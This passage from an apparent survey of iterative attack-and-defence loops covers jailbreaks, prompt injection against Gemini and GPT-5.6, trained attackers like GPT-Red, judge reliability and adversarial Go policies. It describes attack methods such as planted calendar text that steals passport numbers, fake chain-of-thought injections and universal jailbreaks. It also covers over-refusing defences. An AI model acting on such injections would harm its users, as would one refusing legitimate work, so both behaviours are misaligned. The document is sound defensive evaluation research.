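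| Repaired with both, then relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% | 92% |

Without code access or sharing, the loop stopped after two rounds because its own hacker found no new attacks. Opus 4.7 succeeded as often against the resulting version as against the original. With both code access and sharing, the weaker model's repairs blocked every attack from the stronger ones. Code access seems to have helped the hacker find less obvious weaknesses. On one task, hackers with code access twice found a way to slow down the reference solution used for comparison, while none of the 49 attempts without access did.

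The 0% is a replay result, however, because Zhong and colleagues collected the stronger models' KernelBench attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version. Neither model could search for a way around the repairs. The fixes were less effective on Terminal Bench, a more varied benchmark of command-line work. Across 77 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate per attempt fell from 39.2% to 16.7%. The success rate of attacks based on ideas people had published fell only from 50% to 39%, and Zhong and colleagues say that some of these ideas required creative leaps that agents currently miss.

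A developer could use the same loop on a jailbreak judge, with the hacker looking for harmless responses that the judge flags or harmful ones that it passes. Checking whether a repair was correct would be harder, because people disagree more about harm than about whether a program runs.

### Refusal as the defender's easiest shortcut

The scoring program in the third row of the KernelBench table couldn't be cheated because it rejected every solution. To save computing time, Zhong and colleagues had used a stored reference solution as the solver instead of a model. That solution never used a standard method of loading custom code, so the loop didn't detect that the fixer had blocked the method. The team later showed the fixer honest solutions that had failed and told it to relax the repairs. On Terminal Bench, a model acted as solver throughout, but the share of honest attempts accepted still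 fell from 76.1% to 65.2%.

A jailbreak defence can take the same shortcut by refusing everything, which is much easier to learn than telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Less extreme versions are harder to notice, such as a filter that blocks every question about chemistry or an assistant that stops working whenever an email contains an instruction.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RvB*, built the distinction between a real repair and a broken product into their scores. One AI agent attacked a web application for managing a pharmacy, and another used the attack reports to repair its code. They worked on ten known weaknesses for up to five rounds. After each repair, the researchers checked whether the attack still worked and whether the application still ran:

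- **True defence success:** the attack fails and the application works.
- **Service disruption:** the attack fails and the application is broken.

The paper also reports a "fake" success rate, which it describes as the share of attacks that fail because a repair broke the application. However, its formula counts every failed attack, including those stopped by valid repairs. The disruption rate is a clearer measure of damage because it is the difference between the "fake" and true rates.

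True success reached 80% by the third round and 90% by the fifth, with no disruption. A comparison system with cooperating defenders but no attacker had disruption rates of up to 60%. Huang and colleagues think precise attack reports kept the repairing agent from deleting or rewriting code indiscriminately. The test covered ten weaknesses in one application, so each accounts for ten percentage points, and the result needs repeating on more software.

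They also ran four rounds of jailbreaks against a filter with written rules, allowing up to 30 attempts per goal. The filter stopped none of the goals in the first rounds and 45% in the last, and the average number of attempts per successful attack rose from 1.50 to 11.09. It blocked few harmless requests, although the researchers measured this on the kind of prompts they had used to check each revision. Even the first version had stopped 96% of a fixed set of jailbreak requests, so that test could hardly show the improvement.

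### Comparing defences on security and usefulness

Any report of a defence's ASR should therefore also give its benign compliance (the share of legitimate requests it answers) and its task success (the share of legitimate tasks it completes correctly). Counting only refusals can miss a drop in task success. The Self-RedTeam defender answered almost as many of WildJailbreak's harmless requests as the base model did, but it scored 80.0% on ARC-C, a reasoning test, compared with 89.9% for the base model. AdvGRPO's defenders stayed at about 90%.

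As Huang and colleagues did for software, an evaluator can record two results for each run of an agent under prompt injection: whether the attack worked and whether the agent completed the user's task. An agent that stops at the first suspicious sentence is then scored as failing the user's task, even though the attack didn't work.

Two defences are easy to compare when one is better on both measures, as with one pair in Nasr and colleagues' tests on the open model Llama 3.3 70B.

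| Defence on Llama 3.3 70B | Search ASR | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 57% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 82% | 51% |
| PIGuard | 61% | 31% |

Model Armor beats Spotlighting on both measures. PIGuard stops more attacks than Model Armor, but the assistant completes fewer tasks with PIGuard. If both filters have adjustable thresholds, the developer can set them so that the assistant completes the same number of tasks with either, then rerun the attack search and compare the ASRs. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the small gains from filters would remain once developers tuned them to an acceptable false alarm rate.

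If the developer can't match the defences in this way, the choice depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. Let q be the share of tasks that face a determined attacker, H the cost of a successful attack and C the cost of a failed task. PIGuard lowers the ASR by 21 points relative to Model Armor and task completion by about 20, so it is the better choice only if

q × 0.21 × H > (1 − q) × 0.20 × C.

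If one task in 1,000 faces such an attacker, PIGuard is the better choice only if a successful attack does more than about 930 times as much harm as a failed task. If one in ten does, the threshold falls to about eight times. That could favour PIGuard for an assistant that can transfer money and Model Armor for one that only sorts newsletters. A single combined score would hide this choice, so evaluators should publish both figures and let readers weigh the harms for themselves.

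### Human checks and a second judge

People should check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged responses, because checking only the flagged ones can't reveal what the judge missed. Suppose a judge flags 300 of 10,000 responses. People read 100 of the flagged responses and find that 60 are harmful, which suggests about 180 real successes among the 300. They also read 100 of the 9,700 unflagged responses and find two harmful ones, which suggests about 194 missed successes. The estimated total is 374, more than the judge reported, even though two in five of its flags were wrong. But the estimate of missed successes is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 50 to 680, so a useful check of the unflagged responses needs a large sample.

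Zhong and colleagues used a language model to confirm which passing attempts in their audit were hacks, then checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand. They found no false alarms, which supports their claim that the reported hacks were real, but the check doesn't show how many hacks the model mistook for honest work. In a closed loop, developers should repeat the human check on every important version, since both the responses and the tricks change.

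A second judge can filter out false alarms. Suppose two judges make errors independently, and the evaluator counts a response as harmful only if both flag it. If each judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless responses falls from 87% with one judge to about 4% with two. But if each catches 90% of harmful responses, together they catch only 81%. Judges built on similar models may also make the same mistakes, in which case the second one adds little.

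For the final test, the second judge should be one whose verdicts did not shape the defence. AdvGRPO tested its defenders with the classifier recommended for each benchmark, not with GPT-4.1. In *RvB*'s jailbreak experiment, by contrast, Qwen3-32B both wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked. People should also check a new judge's verdicts, because a judge with 6% recall would approve almost any defence. Where the two judges disagree, people should read the responses before the developer counts them either way.

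## Whether repeated rounds make a defence stronger

A series of defences can return to an earlier version even if the judge makes no mistakes and each version stops the attacks that broke the one before. Suppose a filter faces three kinds of jailbreak. Attack A wraps the harmful request in fiction, B claims a false authority, and C splits the request across several messages. A filter strict enough to block all three would refuse too many legitimate requests, so each version blocks only two.

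Suppose version 1 of a defence lets attack A through, and the attack search finds it. The developer blocks A and, to keep over-refusal down, relaxes the rule against attack B. The search then breaks version 2 with B. Version 3 blocks B but lets attack C through, and the patch for C lets A through again, which makes version 4 the same as version 1. Every patch cuts the success rate of the latest attack from 100% to 0%, and every new search finds another attack that succeeds 100% of the time. A developer who replays only the latest attack would count three successful patches, even though the defence is no stronger than when it started.

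### Who commits first

The ASR in this example depends on which side has to commit first.

| Order | What happens | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker commits first | The developer picks a version that blocks the attack | 0% |
| Both choose at once | Each side does best by choosing at random with equal chances | 33% |
| Developer commits first | The attacker picks the attack that this version lets through | 100% |

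Replaying a saved attack tests the case most favourable to the defence, where the attacker commits first. In deployment, the defender commits first. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models jailbreaking as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the defender) commits to a move and a follower (the attacker) observes it and responds.

The developer could try to get the 33% in deployment by drawing a version at random for each request. An attacker who knows the probabilities but can't see which version was drawn would then succeed on a third of attempts. But if the attacker can retry, at least one of ten attempts with attack A would succeed with probability 1 − (2/3)^10, or 98%.

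Co-training most closely resembles a game in which both sides choose at once. Each model trains against its opponent's current behaviour, and the best outcome is a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, a defender at an exact equilibrium is as safe as possible against an attacker who studies it, so the order of moves no longer matters. This result doesn't necessarily hold for AdvGame, whose rewards aren't zero-sum, or for any training run that stops short of equilibrium.

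*MAGIC* (2026), another co-training method, accounts for the fact that the model reads the attacker's prompt before answering. Its definition of equilibrium requires the model to give the best possible answer to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. A model that achieved this could not be caught in the three-attack cycle, because it would judge each individual request correctly. The filter in the example gets caught in the cycle because it can't tell some harmful requests from legitimate ones.

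Updating the attack and the defence in turn may never lead to equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) proves that this process can fail to converge even for a simple linear classifier. Suppose, for example, that one input feature is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the attacker may shift it by 2. The attacker shifts each value past zero, so that its sign indicates the wrong class. Retraining on the shifted inputs reverses how the classifier uses the sign. The attacker then shifts the values the other way, and retraining reverses the classifier again. At equilibrium, the classifier would ignore this feature and rely on others that the attacker can't overturn.

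A developer therefore needs to freeze a co-trained defender and run a new search against it, as Paulus and colleagues did with AdvGame. On their Qwen model, AdvGame reduced PAIR's ASR from 45.0% to 7.2% and TAP's from 48.8% to 10.0%. It reduced GCG's from 61.6% to 25.3%, slightly worse than Self-RedTeam's 23.4%. The smaller gain against GCG is consistent with AdvGame's attacker having trained only on readable prompts.

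### Remembering earlier attacks

The developer in the three-attack example keeps cycling through the same defences partly because each patch responds only to the latest attack. In fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, each side instead responds to the average of all its opponent's past moves. The developer would then let through whichever attack had been rarest, and over many rounds would use each version of the defence about a third of the time.

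Julia Robinson proved that these averages converge to equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game. According to *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024), one of the oldest open problems in game theory is whether the time this takes always grows only polynomially. In games like the three-attack example, where each attack beats exactly one defence, the time grows only polynomially if the players break ties consistently, but faster if they break them in the worst possible way.

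The guarantee covers the average of all the versions. The latest version still lets one attack through every time, so a developer who releases only that version gains nothing. Neural fictitious self-play, which *XDO* (2021) describes, avoids this problem by training a second network to imitate the average of all the past strategies.

Double oracle methods keep a list of defences and a list of attacks. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) gives the steps:

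1. Find the equilibrium of the game restricted to the two lists. This gives a mixture of defences and a mixture of attacks.
2. Find the best possible response to each mixture, whether or not it is already on a list.
3. Add any new responses to the lists and repeat. Stop when neither side finds one.

The three-attack example takes five rounds:

| Round | Defences listed | Attacks listed | Mixture of defences | ASR of listed attacks | ASR of best possible attack |
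|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | Version 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1, 2 | A | Version 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 1, 2 | A, B | Half 1, half 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | A, B | Version 3 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | A, B, C | A third each | 33% | 33% |

Keeping the old attacks ends the cycle, but the defence does not improve steadily. In round 4 it scores better than in round 3 because it stops every attack on the list, but it is more vulnerable to a new attack. A developer who stopped at round 4 would therefore release a weaker defence than the one from round 3.

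In a finite game, a double oracle method finishes in at most as many rounds as there are strategies. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) notes that it often stops much earlier, but in the worst case it has to list every strategy. For jailbreaks, that would mean an astronomical number of prompts. The guarantee also requires exact best responses. Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), the version for large games, trains a model to find each response. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out that the trained response isn't guaranteed to be good, so the procedure may stop too early.

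### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

The most thorough test of repeated rounds comes from the board game Go. In 2022 *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* showed that a program that loses to human amateurs could beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go system, by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. This cyclic attack won 97% of games. A human who has seen the attack can easily avoid it.

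*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already built the first, which started a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. The second alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the new KataGo. For the third, the team trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional neural network like KataGo's, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness.

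The researchers tested each defence by freezing it and training an adversary over thousands of games against the frozen copy. The adversary could query the network but not read its weights. The table includes an earlier result from 2023. "Visits" are the positions the defended program examines before each move. More visits mean stronger play, and 64 are enough for KataGo to outplay humans.

| Defended program | Adversary | Adversary's training compute relative to the defended program's | Adversary's win rate |
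|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary from the loop | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic, "atari" | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
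| After nine rounds | New cyclic, "stall" | 9% | 91% at 512 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

The extra training needed to beat the vision transformer took less compute than training the transformer. The adversary's total compute looks high by comparison only because the transformer's training was short and the total includes training the older adversary that the new one started from.

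With at least 16 visits, each version of the nine-round program usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. The program failed because attackers kept finding new variants of one idea, not because it forgot old defences as in the three-attack cycle. Except for the gift attack, which tricks KataGo into giving away two stones, all the new attacks were cyclic. They differed in details such as the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which make little difference to a human defender.

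The nine rounds did help at 4,096 visits, where the "atari" adversary levelled off at a 4% win rate, whereas the original attack had won 97% against the undefended program. But the rounds took about 6,600 GPU-days, and the "atari" adversary, which had no access to the intermediate versions, needed only about 1,400 to win four games in five at 512 visits. The defended program also became worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the undefended version.

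Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than elsewhere, because an attacker has few legal moves and the programs far exceed human skill. However, a chatbot has the advantage of being able to refuse a suspicious request, while a Go program has to keep playing. The team suggests PSRO and less compute-intensive ways of finding varied attacks, because the attacker's side of the loop used 18 times as much compute as the defender's.

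*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a later network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues report that it handled a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

### Warning search agents about known attacks

In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a shorter loop on language models that answer questions by searching the web. The attacker adds a forged page to the search results. This attack is closely related to prompt injection, but the page contains false facts instead of instructions. An evolutionary search keeps up to ten written strategies for forging pages and rewrites them after comparing successful and failed attempts. The defence is a warning in the agent's system prompt that describes the strategies exposed so far.

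In each of three rounds, the agent first faces new strategies with the warning from the previous round, then faces them again with an updated warning. An attack succeeds if the agent relies on the forged page or if the page's contradictions make it refuse to answer. These are the average success rates across five models and three sets of 100 questions:

| Round | Before the warning is updated | After the warning is updated |
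|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% (no warning yet) | 61.8% |
| 2 | 64.2% | 60.5% |
| 3 | 65.2% | 64.9% |

The first warning lowered the success rate by 12.8 points, the second by 3.7 and the third by 0.3. By the third round, telling the agents exactly which strategies they faced made almost no difference on average.

The same kind of patch can last on one model and hardly work on another, a difference the average does not show. On one set of questions, the first warning raised GLM-5.1's accuracy from 30% to 82%, and it stayed between 78% and 82% for the remaining rounds. Qwen3-Max's accuracy on the same questions rose only from 20% without a warning to 25% at the end.

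Most of the successful attacks made the agents refuse to answer, and these refusals accounted for about three quarters of the successes in the third round. The agents' standard instructions required them to refuse whenever documents clearly contradicted each other, so a single forged page could trigger a refusal. Letting the agents weigh the sources might help more than adding another warning.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the attacker was improving. When they kept the warning fixed, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points between the first and third rounds in all six settings in their main comparison. They then used Qwen3-Max to test the attackers from each round against the defenders from each round. Accuracy stayed between 18% and 28%, and with 100 questions each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. There was no sign that the last defender had forgotten earlier attacks,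 but the test is too small to show that the defender had improved.

### Compute for attack and defence

If neither side can win outright, the defender may still be able to increase the effort an attack takes faster than its own effort grows. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024, with a 2025 version at the machine-learning conference ICML) measured this for models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. The study mostly used classifiers, such as spam filters, because it is clear when an attack on a classifier has succeeded.

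Size alone did not reliably protect a model. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, though, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to attack.

The team then trained the models in rounds. Each round added 200 new attacks, optimised against the current model, to the pool of earlier ones. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute in total.

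To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs to reach an ASR of 2% as the defender trains for longer. On a graph with logarithmic scales the results lie close to a straight line, so

attack compute ≈ k × (defence compute)^s.

The slope s was below 1 for every model size, so doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. If s were 0.5, the defender would have to quadruple its compute to double the attacker's. But larger models had a higher k, so attacking them took more compute for the same amount of defender compute. The team concludes that the defender could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues as models grow.

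That conclusion depends on extrapolating well beyond the sizes tested, and on the attacker using familiar methods. Training against suffixes also protected larger models when the attack text appeared slightly earlier in the prompt, but it gave no model reliable protection when the text came at the start. The slopes were worse for the defender whenever the attack changed. As in Go, more rounds made known attacks harder to carry out but did not protect against every variation.

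### Telling progress from cycling

A developer can check for cycling by running every saved attack against every version. In the three-attack example, attack A's success rates against versions 1 to 4 would be 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%, and the return to 100% would show the cycle. In Go, a table of such results showed that old attacks stayed blocked.

The table also needs an attack search tuned to each new version, because the best attack settings differ between defences. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for reinforcement-learning agents against 432 attackers that differed only in their settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against one defence had little overlap with the strongest 5% against another.

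The attacker's cost per success can show progress that the ASR misses. *TRACE* (2026) defines it as

cost per success = average budget spent per goal ÷ ASR per goal,

and divides the result by the same figure for the undefended model. Suppose an attacker spends an average of 20 queries per goal on the undefended model and 120 on version 5, and breaks 80% of goals in both cases. The cost per success rises from 25 queries to 150, a ratio of 6, although the ASR hasn't changed. If the attack never succeeds, the formula gives no finite cost, and the developer can report only the budget spent.

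*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost in dollars of finding the first universal jailbreak, rather than the average cost per jailbreak, because real attackers may need only one. An average can also mislead when many of the successes are near copies. If a search finds 100 variants of a single trick, dividing its total cost by 100 understates the cost of discovering the trick.

The developer should also track how often new kinds of attack appear. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, the final pool of ten strategies included four from the starting set, two from the first round, one from the second and three from the third, so the supply showed no sign of running out. A standard statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate, puts a number on this:

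chance that the next success is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total successes.

If a search produces 200 successful attacks and six kinds appear only once, the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is about 3%. This estimate applies only to further successes from the same search. An attacker model that keeps reusing a few tricks will also produce few new kinds, so a low figure is more convincing when several different attackers independently produce similarly low figures.

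## Closed loops at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have published results from attacking their own systems, revising them and attacking them again. Their reported success rates range from 0% to more than 90%, sometimes for the same model. The usefulness of such a figure depends on who built the attack, what the company trained on it, what it held out and who measured the result.

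### Google DeepMind's searches against Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes tests that Google DeepMind has run on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. In each test, Gemini reads an email or calendar event containing planted text meant to make it send the attacker a private detail from the user's conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker can't see the conversation, so the same text has to work in many different conversations. The team therefore measures the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of 500 held-out conversations in which the best text from a search succeeds. The team picks that text by its score on the same 500 conversations, which may overstate the ASR by a few percentage points.

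Three automated searches write the planted text. The first adapts TAP. Gemini either sends the data or doesn't, and TAP's judge had difficulty ranking the failures, so the team instead measured the number of edits between Gemini's output and the function call the attacker wanted. In the second, Actor-Critic, one model writes candidates and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability Gemini assigns to the attacker's function call. The third, Beam Search, appends random tokens and keeps those that raise this probability. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defence, at least one search succeeded more than 70% of the time in every scenario, and finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

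The team then added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time, and attacked each in two ways. It replayed attack texts that had worked against the undefended model, and it ran the searches again with the defence in place. The table gives the highest ASR across the three searches for attacks that used the calendar to steal passport numbers.

| Defence added to Gemini 2.0 | Replayed attacks | Fresh searches |
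|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning placed after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini checking its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Filter comparing the response with the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Filter comparing the response with the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

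Adaptive attacks did better than saved ones against six of the eight defences, and some individual searches improved far more than the table shows. Actor-Critic's ASR against Spotlighting, for example, rose from 18% to 82%. Against two of the filters, however, the saved attacks did better. One of these filters had an ASR of 15% under adaptive attacks and 68% under saved attacks, so a team that ran only adaptive attacks would have overestimated its protection. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the searches a poor score to optimise, much as in gradient masking.

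The warning and the last filter held up best, but both may work only in this simple test, in which the attacker needs just one extra function call. The warning tells Gemini not to reveal private information, so it could also hinder a user who wants to share a passport number with a travel agent, for example.

For Gemini 2.5, the team trained the model itself to resist injections. A language model rewrote the successful injections into thousands of variants, covering other styles and situations. To get safe responses to these variants, the team ran Gemini with the warning in place and kept the responses in which it did only what the user had asked. The team then trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and used reinforcement learning to train it further against attacks. The team held out some tools, including the calendar, as well as the test conversations and the private details in them, but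 used the same attack methods (TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search) in both training and the final test.

The team first replayed 1,799 prompts with texts optimised against Gemini 2.0. They succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. Then it ran the searches again, this time directly on Gemini 2.5, with these results for passport numbers:

| Tool the attacker used | TAP, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Actor-Critic, 2.0 → 2.5 | Beam Search, 2.0 → 2.5 |
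|---|---|---|---|
| Email (included in training) | 99.8% → 53.6% | 66.2% → 40.8% | 74.8% → 4.2% |
| Calendar (held out) | 100% → 94.6% | 96.8% → 59.6% | 98.6% → 0% |

Across the six comparisons, the ASR fell by 47 percentage points on average. But an attacker would choose the most effective search, which was TAP in both rows. TAP's ASR nearly halved for the tool in the training data but fell by only five points for the held-out tool. The replay's 18% is not directly comparable with the 94.6% because the replay covered different tools, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the replay alone would have led them to overestimate Gemini 2.5's robustness.

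The comparison also can't isolate the training's effect, because Gemini 2.5 differs from its predecessor in many other ways. The team thinks the newer model's greater capability partly offset the training, since models that follow instructions better can be easier to hijack. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut the attack success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had held TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so in this scenario a few added instructions protected Gemini far more than the training did.

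The team cites Gemini's score on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbots' answers, as evidence that the training did not make the model less useful. Gemini matched other leading models there, but the ranking would not show whether it had begun ignoring harmless instructions in emails.

Google DeepMind made all these measurements itself. The closest thing to an outside check is the AgentDojo search that Nasr and colleagues ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their team included several of the same researchers.

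### A trained attacker at OpenAI

Google DeepMind's searches start again for each scenario. OpenAI instead trained one attacker, GPT-Red, to write prompt injections for many scenarios. It started from GPT-5.5 and learned by self-play against varied defenders, using about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. During an attack, GPT-Red can send drafts to the target, read the full response and write programs that test many variants before it submits a final version. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. *GPT-Red* reports that adding defenders with different strengths made the attacker look for each defender's weaknesses.

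OpenAI first compared GPT-Red with people, using a copy of the scenarios from a public prompt injection contest held in late 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* announcement, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. These scenarios and goals were new to GPT-Red, so the result is good evidence that its skill transfers. But part of its lead comes from being able to test drafts on the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without querying the target, and did much better when it could query. OpenAI cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never try.

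GPT-Red has also successfully attacked a system in real use. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents on practical work, had installed an agent-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. It had already used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red on earlier models. For one test, OpenAI ranked the attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. It also held out all the agentic coding tasks and one dataset from each broad area of use, such as web search.

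The results for GPT-5.6 in the next table all come from OpenAI. Most appear in the paper and its announcement. The result for known injections is from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and the result for a selection of GPT-Red's strongest attacks is from MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Type of test | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Fresh search | 0.05% of attempts |
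| GPT-Red's injections in the contest scenarios | Fresh search | Under 4% of attempts |
| Human injections from the contest | Replay | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Replay | 4.1% |
| Known injections in search results and function calls | Replay | 9.0% |
| A selection of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Replay | Under 23% |
| Attacks, datasets and coding tasks held out of training | Replay | 11% to just under 50% |

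The best-known of these figures, 0.05%, covers only direct injections, which arrive as chat messages. Many of these tasks have rules that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN or always answering in a set format. The figure is weak evidence about text planted in a web page, where GPT-Red's rate was higher.

The figure is also a rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 39% chance in 1,000.

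The more serious limitation is that GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could revise its drafts during the test, so it did search for new attacks on GPT-5.6, but its weights had never been updated against that model. *GPT-Red* does not report retraining an attacker against GPT-5.6. The 0.05% success rate therefore shows that GPT-5.6 resists new attacks from the model that supplied its training data, but a retrained attacker could succeed more often.

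OpenAI's training runs suggest that retraining the attacker could matter a lot. In a smaller self-play experiment, the attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. GPT-5.6 was tested after the defender's update but before the attacker had adapted, when the success rate should be near its lowest. The same experiments also give some reason to expect lasting progress, because the defenders' resistance to held-out direct injections rose fairly steadily during self-play, and faster than it did against attackers that did not learn.

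The perfect score on human attacks comes from replaying texts that people wrote for an older model, so the held-out results are more informative. They show that GPT-5.6 still had trouble with strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks, although some of the failures may be grading errors.

A fake chain-of-thought attack plants text that imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's conclusion as one it has already reached. OpenAI's researchers had not seen this attack before GPT-Red found it. MIT Technology Review reports that an unconnected team found a very similar attack around the same time, during a contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025, although OpenAI says GPT-Red found it first. Outsiders can evidently discover such techniques with far less computing power than GPT-Red uses.

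OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less practice with images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. Jessica Ji, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that the self-play results looked very promising but that human expertise would remain important. OpenAI already gives GPT-Red attacks that people have invented and asks it for variations.

### OpenAI's search for a universal jailbreak

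OpenAI separately looked for universal jailbreaks, each of which works on many forbidden requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the series, performed about as well as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test of the model alone. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the filters around it. Some read the model's internal activity while it writes, and others sort messages by topic. Anything suspicious goes to a slower reasoning model that can block the response. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the layered filters caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

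The search combined optimisation, reinforcement learning and repeated attempts at test time. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, and measured the share of tasks that an attacker could complete with all the safeguards in place. This is a demanding measure because the tasks often take hundreds of steps, and one blocked step can spoil the whole task.

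With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker initially completed 10.0% of the tasks. OpenAI then added further mitigations, which it does not describe in detail, and the success rate of the same jailbreak fell to 0%. OpenAI reports no success rate from a new search for jailbreaks against the updated system, though it planned to continue automated attacks after release.

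Human testers found more. Four private firms attacked the safeguards for over a month from 3 June 2026, and OpenAI used their findings to revise both its policies and the system. In several further rounds, the UK AI Security Institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI responded. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently with no loss of skill. By the release in July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks reported, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

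Unlike a real attacker, the institute's testers could read the exact policy wording, the reasoning of the model that blocks responses and the filters' verdicts as they worked. OpenAI publishes no success rate or query count from these rounds, so their results can't be compared with the 10.0%. The rounds still show that the automated search had missed some weaknesses, and that blocking the reported jailbreaks did not stop the institute from finding others.

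OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It also says that they can inconvenience people with legitimate requests, who may retry with a less capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for updated versions released in August, describes the same safeguards and similar jailbreak results.

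### Anthropic's filters and human testers

Anthropic has relied more on people to find jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced filters that check the inputs and outputs of the company's model, Claude. The filters learn from examples that a language model generates from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. Another model judges an attack by checking whether Claude's answer covers a minimum number of topics from a list of what a comprehensive answer would include.

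NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts* relays Anthropic's account of the first large human test. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined as one that gets Claude to answer all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. A tester who got nine detailed answers would still have failed, so the filters may have let some dangerous answers through.

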